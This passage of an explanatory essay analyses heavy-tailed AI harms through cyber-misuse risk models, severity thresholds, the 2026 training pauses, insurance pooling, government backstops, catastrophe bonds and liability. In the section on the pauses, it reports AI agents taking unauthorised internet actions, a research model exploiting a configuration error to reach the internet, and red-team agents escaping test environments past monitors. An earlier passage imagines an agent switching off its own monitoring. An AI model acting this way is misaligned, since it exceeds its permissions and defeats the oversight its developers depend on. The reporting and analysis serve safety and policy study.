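Another approach starts with known kinds of attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cybercrime, from simple phishing to espionage by states. For each, they calculate

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

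If 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by 50%, the expected harm rises to about five times as much.

An attacker has to complete every step of an attack, such as getting into a network, gaining wider access and stealing data, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If an attack needs ten steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 80% to 90%, the overall chance of success more than triples, from 11% to 35%.

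The team first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past cases and security data. The next step was to estimate how the factors would change if AI could solve progressively harder tasks from two cybersecurity tests. Nine experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other scenarios, the team used an AI model to simulate five different experts.

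The models estimate that the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. Murray and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. The models assume that criminals have full access to AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't improve their own methods in response. For the one scenario that both human experts and AI estimators assessed, the experts' estimate of the increase was in places more than ten times the AI estimate.

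The two apparent falls in harm, for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, show how sensitive an average can be to its tail. They arose partly because the AI estimators expected current tools to hinder the attackers, and partly because the estimators often replaced a wide, skewed range of possible values with a narrower, more symmetric one. Removing the high values lowered the average, even where the attacks had become no less dangerous.

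The choice of distribution also limits the tail. For quantities such as damage, the team uses a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. If these values are $0.1 million, $1 million and $20 million, the mean is about $4 million, and damage above $20 million is impossible in the model. If one successful attack in 1,000 actually did $10 billion of damage, the true mean would be about $14 million, and the model would omit most of the expected harm.

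Murray and colleagues write that damage per attack probably has a fat tail and that modelling the tail separately would improve accuracy. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives the same advice. It focuses on historically common attacks, arguing that new kinds are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. But if damage has a long tail, new kinds of attack could account for a large share of the harm even though they may well be a small share of attacks.

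The models' results also describe uncertainty about average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. The results would be the same whether a thousand successful attacks were spread over a year or all happened in one hour through the same software flaw. The models are therefore most useful for comparing defences against familiar crimes. Someone planning for a catastrophe would need to add failures that affect many targets at once and a separate tail for extreme harm.

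### Which measures help under which tail

The value of a safety measure can depend heavily on how long the tail is. In the table, accidents cause an average of 1 unit of harm. The first three rows show how much of the expected harm each measure removes. The last row shows the reserve needed to cover all but the worst year in a thousand, assuming 50 accidents a year.

| | Exponential | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Pareto, α = 1.1 |
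|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent half of all accidents, whatever their size | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prevent half of the accidents below 10 units only | 50% | 41% | 19% |
| Limit every accident to 10 units | 0.005% | 12% | 57% |
| Reserve, in average years of harm | 1.5 | About 10 | About 35 |

Preventing accidents of every size is equally valuable under all three distributions, so a developer who can do that doesn't need to know how long the tail is. Learning from common accidents becomes less valuable as the tail gets longer, unless the fixes also prevent large accidents. Limiting the size of each accident is almost worthless under a thin tail but is the best of the three measures under the longest tail.

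For AI, such a limit could restrict how much money an agent can spend, how many machines it can control, or how many customers receive an update at once. The limit has to apply to groups of agents as well as individual ones, because a thousand agents that can each spend $10,000 can together spend $10 million.

Using diverse AI models is worth the expense mainly if harms are long-tailed, because it makes simultaneous failures less likely but does little to reduce average harm.

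Fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong, help whether harms are thin-tailed or long-tailed. They help most when harm grows quickly over time. They must not depend on the system that has failed. For example, if an agent can switch off its own monitoring, the loss of monitoring should automatically stop the agent.

Reserves help people recover, and they don't have to be money. A hospital that keeps paper records and staff who can work without software has a reserve against an AI failure. Reserves can cover an ordinary bad year under any of these distributions, but the reserve needed to cover an extreme year grows steeply as the tail lengthens, and no reserve can compensate for ruin.

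A rule that pauses development after a serious incident works best if a moderate incident comes before a catastrophic one. Suppose the rule applies to any accident above 10 units. If severity is exponential, the first accident to trigger the rule will almost certainly be far below 1,000 units. If severity follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, that first accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 1,000 units. With an index of 0.5, as in some records of wars and data breaches, the chance is 1 in 10. A longer tail therefore strengthens the case for triggers that don't require damage, such as a near miss or a dangerous ability found in testing.

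### Severity thresholds in law and company policy

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks.

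OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for responding to dangerous AI abilities. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial threshold was at least a hundred times California's.

Either threshold is a reasonable way to decide which risks deserve special attention, but neither distinguishes between disasters above it. Losses above $1 billion would average $3 billion under a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, and $11 billion with a tail index of 1.1.

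California's definition also leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents, and the word "foreseeable" may exclude a true black swan. Publishing disaster scenarios could therefore also have a legal effect, because a risk is harder to call unforeseeable after somebody has described it in detail.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods for measuring AI risk. They point out that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act largely leave the details of risk assessment undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown by listing the component failures that could lead to one, but general-purpose AI has no comparable list. Two companies could therefore use the same severity threshold and reach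 very different conclusions about whether a model crosses it.

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023), the legal scholar Noam Kolt goes beyond thresholds and proposes principles for what he calls algorithmic preparedness. He argues that companies have too little incentive to prevent harms that spread across society, and that most proposed rules deal with immediate risks. He wants regulators to plan for extreme harms before they occur. This would help with late triggers, but regulators would still need a way to decide which imagined harms deserve money, which is the problem dark speculation is meant to solve.

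### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic showed that AI companies will sometimes stop training after a warning. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic then paused some of its own. Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorised action on the internet during tests. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026), the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed.

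OpenAI paused model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without being detected by its monitors.

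The search also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many popular web programs use. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers had fixed it in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. This is good evidence that a pause can help prevent a shared failure, although OpenAI could have run the same search without one.

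The decision to restart was the weaker part of the process. OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes. A company that loses money while it is paused has an incentive to judge its own fixes favourably.

On 30 November, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported another pause at Anthropic, which was delaying its next model. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer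 if its safety work was not ready by January. Anthropic says it has used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them an agent could have exploited.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors. If each round of improvement now takes 60 days, the wait makes it 23% longer, but if AI cut a round to seven days, the wait would triple its length. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is slow, but it limits development to about 26 rounds a year however capable the models become. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most six rounds a year.

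A scheduled wait avoids the main weakness of an incident trigger, because it applies even if the first serious failure would be a catastrophe. But two weeks may pass without anyone finding the problem. The wait would protect more if it couldn't end until outside evaluators had completed specified tests. Anthropic now decides whether to extend its own delay, and its rivals can keep training.

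## Insuring losses that may be too large to pool

Insurance works by pooling. If thousands of businesses each face a small chance of a large loss, an insurer can collect a modest premium from all of them and pay the few that have losses, because the average loss across the group is far more predictable than any one member's loss. Pooling fails if losses have a long enough tail or happen together, and AI losses could do both.

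### When pooling stops working

If an insurer holds n independent policies whose losses follow the same distribution with finite variance, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy shrinks as 1/√n. An insurer with 100 policies therefore needs about a tenth as much spare capital per policy as an insurer with one.

Power-law losses follow a different rule, because an extreme total usually comes from one huge loss. The average of n losses exceeds t when their total exceeds nt, so for large t

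P(average > t) ≈ n × S(nt) = n^(1−α) × S(t).

To keep this probability fixed as n grows, t has to change in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). With 100 policies, the extreme loss per policy is therefore about 0.2 times that of a single policy if the tail index α is 1.5, the same if α is 1, and about 3 times as large if α is 0.8. (The rule leaves out the expected loss, which matters when α is above 1. When α is above 2, the 1/√n rule applies to all but the most extreme losses.)

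The table shows the loss per policy that an insurer should expect to exceed once in 1,000 years. The exponential losses have a mean of 1, and the Pareto losses have a minimum of 1.

| Losses | One policy | 100 policies | 10,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.9 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 100 | 25 | 7.6 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,020 |
| Pareto, α = 0.8 | 5,600 | 18,000 | 56,000 |

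With a tail index of 1.5, pooling works but is expensive. The expected loss is 3 per policy, and an insurer with 100 policies needs funds of about eight times its total expected loss to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. With exponential losses, it needs only 1.3 times. With an index below 1, adding policies to the pool increases the risk per policy.

*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, 2022) proves that this reversal holds at every threshold when Pareto losses have an infinite mean. Suppose two insurers each hold one policy with an index of 1 and a minimum loss of 1. Each has a 10% chance of paying more than 10. If they split both losses equally, that chance rises to 11.5%, because each insurer is now exposed to both policies and half of a very large loss can still exceed 10. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that insurers facing such losses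 would not share them at all. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) points out that the advice reverses for gains. Someone who funds research with equally long-tailed payoffs should spread the money widely.

*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) says the reversal happens because diversification always makes small payments more likely. An insurer usually accepts this in return for protection against large payments, but it may get no such protection if the mean loss is infinite.

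These theorems assume that a loss can be any size, but an insurer can limit what each policy pays. Suppose the index is 0.8 and no policy pays more than 1,000 times the minimum loss. The worst payment in a thousand years is then 1,000 times the minimum loss for a single policy, but about 50 times the minimum per policy in a pool of 100. Pooling works again because policyholders bear the part of any loss above the limit. If losses can reach a million times the minimum, the policy covers only about 21% of the expected loss.

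### Losses that arrive together

Limits on individual policies don't solve the problem of many firms failing at once. Suppose the 10,000 firms in the earlier example each buy $1 million of cover for $1,000 a year, so the insurer collects $10 million a year. If the firms fail independently, $30 million is enough to pay the claims in practically any year. If they all depend on one model and fail together, the insurer faces $10 billion in claims about once in a thousand years, which equals the premiums it would collect over that whole period.

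Even a weak correlation between losses limits how much pooling can reduce risk. If the losses on any two policies have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below a tenth of a single policy's, however many policies the insurer sells.

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses of advanced AI, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. Many firms keep a second developer's model as a backup, which should limit the damage from an outage. A backup would not help if an appeal ruling widened liability for AI, because that one ruling could raise the cost of claims on thousands of policies at once, even if no system had failed. The proposal notes that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market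 close to collapse in the 1980s.

### Exclusions and small limits

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that AI was too much of a "black box" (Riedenstein, 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately.

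In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording that most American commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One form, CG 40 48, removes cover for harms such as defamation in advertising. Another, CG 40 47, also removes cover for bodily injury. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in insurers' general liability filings across 49 states by mid-2026.

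A filing gives an insurer the option of excluding AI, but many may not use it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is still "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that exclusions would be a backward step and that it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

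Insurers sell only small amounts of cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, though sources disagreed about the amount. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

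Some of the new policies also have gaps where the danger may be greatest. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. Both kinds of policy could exclude losses caused by an agent that exceeds its instructions.

These decisions are only weak evidence that AI losses have a long tail, because an insurer that could not estimate the average loss would also want to exclude a thin-tailed risk. But they are consistent with insurers fearing that one failure could affect many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He worried instead about a fault in a widely used model leading to thousands of claims at once. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of his study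 of AI risk, Martin Eling similarly considers errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable, but finds failures that hit many organisations together much harder to cover.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that on 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, which a company must submit to American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. The company adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

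Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders may sue over any they leave out. Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, and Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such long lists are common. The insurance warning gives no probability or dollar figure, so it can't be used to estimate the tail. It confirms that a leading developer expects to bear the largest losses itself, at least as far as its funds allow.

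### The $100 billion scenario

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at $100 billion, with wider economic losses in the trillions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (July 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

The proposal *Underwriting the Agent Economy* assumes a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage and argues that the United States could lose several trillion dollars of output over the next five years. It does not derive the $100 billion from a model of what would fail or estimate the probability of such a loss. Its estimate of lost output relies on two scenarios that University of Cambridge researchers published in 2014 and 2015, before today's AI agents existed. One involves malicious code hidden in business software, and the other involves a cyberattack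 on the American power grid.

The proposal's own comparisons suggest a smaller multiple. It puts the lives and property lost in the attacks of 11 September 2001 at $56 billion in 2026 dollars, and the total economic cost at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. At that multiple, $100 billion of damage would mean a total loss of about $270 billion. A total of $3 trillion would require a multiple of 30. The proposal argues that the wider damage could be worse for AI if insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting the technology and investors fled, and that the American government limited the harm in 2001 by stepping in when insurers stopped covering terrorism. These are reasons to expect a multiple above 2.7, but they don't establish one as high as 30.

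Some people in the industry told the Financial Times that such warnings were overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance. The company does sell that insurance, and Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder, replied that businesses can't adopt AI until somebody has measured and managed the risk. The co-authors' names add little support for this number, because the proposal states that most of them do not necessarily endorse all its claims.

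The commercial motive is a good reason to distrust an unsupported number, but the scenario does not promote ordinary insurance. According to the proposal, private insurers could cover disasters up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and losses above $50 billion would need government help. Insurers would benefit from that help too, since they would not have to cover the worst losses. The $100 billion figure is best used as a stress test to work out who would pay for a loss of that size.

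### Government backstops

Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs American nuclear liability, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident. The owners of all the country's reactors then share the next $13 billion or so. The law caps the industry's liability there and commits Congress only to consider further compensation, so victims bear whatever Congress decides not to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* incorrectly assigns the loss above the cap to the government.

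A liability cap weakens developers' incentive to take care most when losses have the heaviest tails, which is also when a backstop is most needed. Suppose AI disasters do at least $100 million of damage and developers are liable for the first $13.5 billion. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, only 6% of the expected loss lies above the cap, so developers keep nearly the full incentive to prevent disasters. If the index is 1.1, which means a heavier tail, 56% lies above the cap.

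The shared layer has the opposite effect, because each owner pays for the others' mistakes and so has a reason to watch them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reactor operators set up a body that inspects plants, and a mutual insurer (one that its customers own) rewards good results with lower premiums. Serious incidents have since declined sharply. AI developers could form a similar mutual, but it would have few members. If five developers shared a $13 billion loss, each would owe $2.6 billion, and the accident might also have ruined confidence in all five. A fault that several of them had in common could leave few or no unharmed members to pay.

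After 2001, the American government created a different kind of backstop for terrorism losses. It pays most of an insurer's losses above a deductible and charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies. Neither insurers nor the government has to pay for losses above $100 billion a year, so the rest falls on policyholders and victims unless Congress acts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence of moral hazard, which is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the loss.

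Moral hazard could be worse for AI than for terrorism. The owner of an office tower can do little to stop terrorists, so cheap cover has a limited effect on the danger. An AI developer, however, decides how to train, test and release the system that might cause a disaster. A government backstop would encourage developers to build riskier systems unless the government charged premiums based on each developer's safety and made cover conditional on outside inspection.

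Refusing to create a backstop would not entirely remove the problem, because developers may still expect the government to rescue them or compensate their victims, as governments often do after disasters. A formal scheme at least lets the government set conditions and collect premiums beforehand.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond moves risk from an insurer or company, called the sponsor, to investors. The investors put up money at the start, and the sponsor keeps it in a trust and pays them interest. If a defined disaster happens, the sponsor takes some or all of the money to pay claims. Investors can lose only what they put in, so the sponsor bears any loss above that.

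This certainty of payment is expensive. Suppose a $1 billion bond has a 1% chance of paying out each year, so its expected annual loss is $10 million. If investors want 8% a year above a safe return, the sponsor pays $80 million a year, or eight times the expected loss. Investors accept lower returns on hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably lower the price of technology shares, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that AI companies account for about three quarters of the American stock market's returns since late 2022. Investors would demand a higher return on an AI catastrophe bond because they would lose money on it at the same time as on their shares.

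Some advocates hope that the price of such bonds would show what informed investors think of the danger. The bonds could also encourage developers to be careful, if safer developers paid less interest. But investors know much less about a developer's systems than the developer does, so the price is informative only if someone independent inspects those systems first. A developer that has sold a bond also has less reason to prevent the losses the bond covers, until it needs to sell another. Such bonds provide about 0.5% of cover in cyber insurance, where the same difficulties arise.

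### Liability beyond a company's assets

Lawmakers could instead make developers liable for all the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and victims would bear the rest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. That is more than the $100 billion scenario, but the company has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Its shares might be worth far more than its cash, but they would lose much of their value after a disaster.

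Bankruptcy therefore caps what a company pays for the harm it causes. If a company with $131 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected payment is only $131 million. A company that cared only about money would spend no more than that to remove the risk, or about 1% of what removing it would be worth to everyone else. The incentive is even weaker for a small developer with little to lose.

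One proposed remedy is to make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company cannot. This gives rivals a reason to demand better safety from one another, but it also makes careful developers pay for reckless ones. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, would instead have courts award extra damages for near misses. If an accident did $10 million of harm but had a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm, the court would add about $1 billion in damages. The developer would pay for the risk while it was still solvent. However, courts would have to estimate the tail, and developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses. The extra damages would also have no effect on a catastrophe that came without a smaller accident first.

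If a disaster left nobody to compensate, none of these arrangements would pay anything. Insurers or governments could still make such a disaster less likely by setting conditions for coverage, such as independent testing before a release, provided those conditions address its causes.
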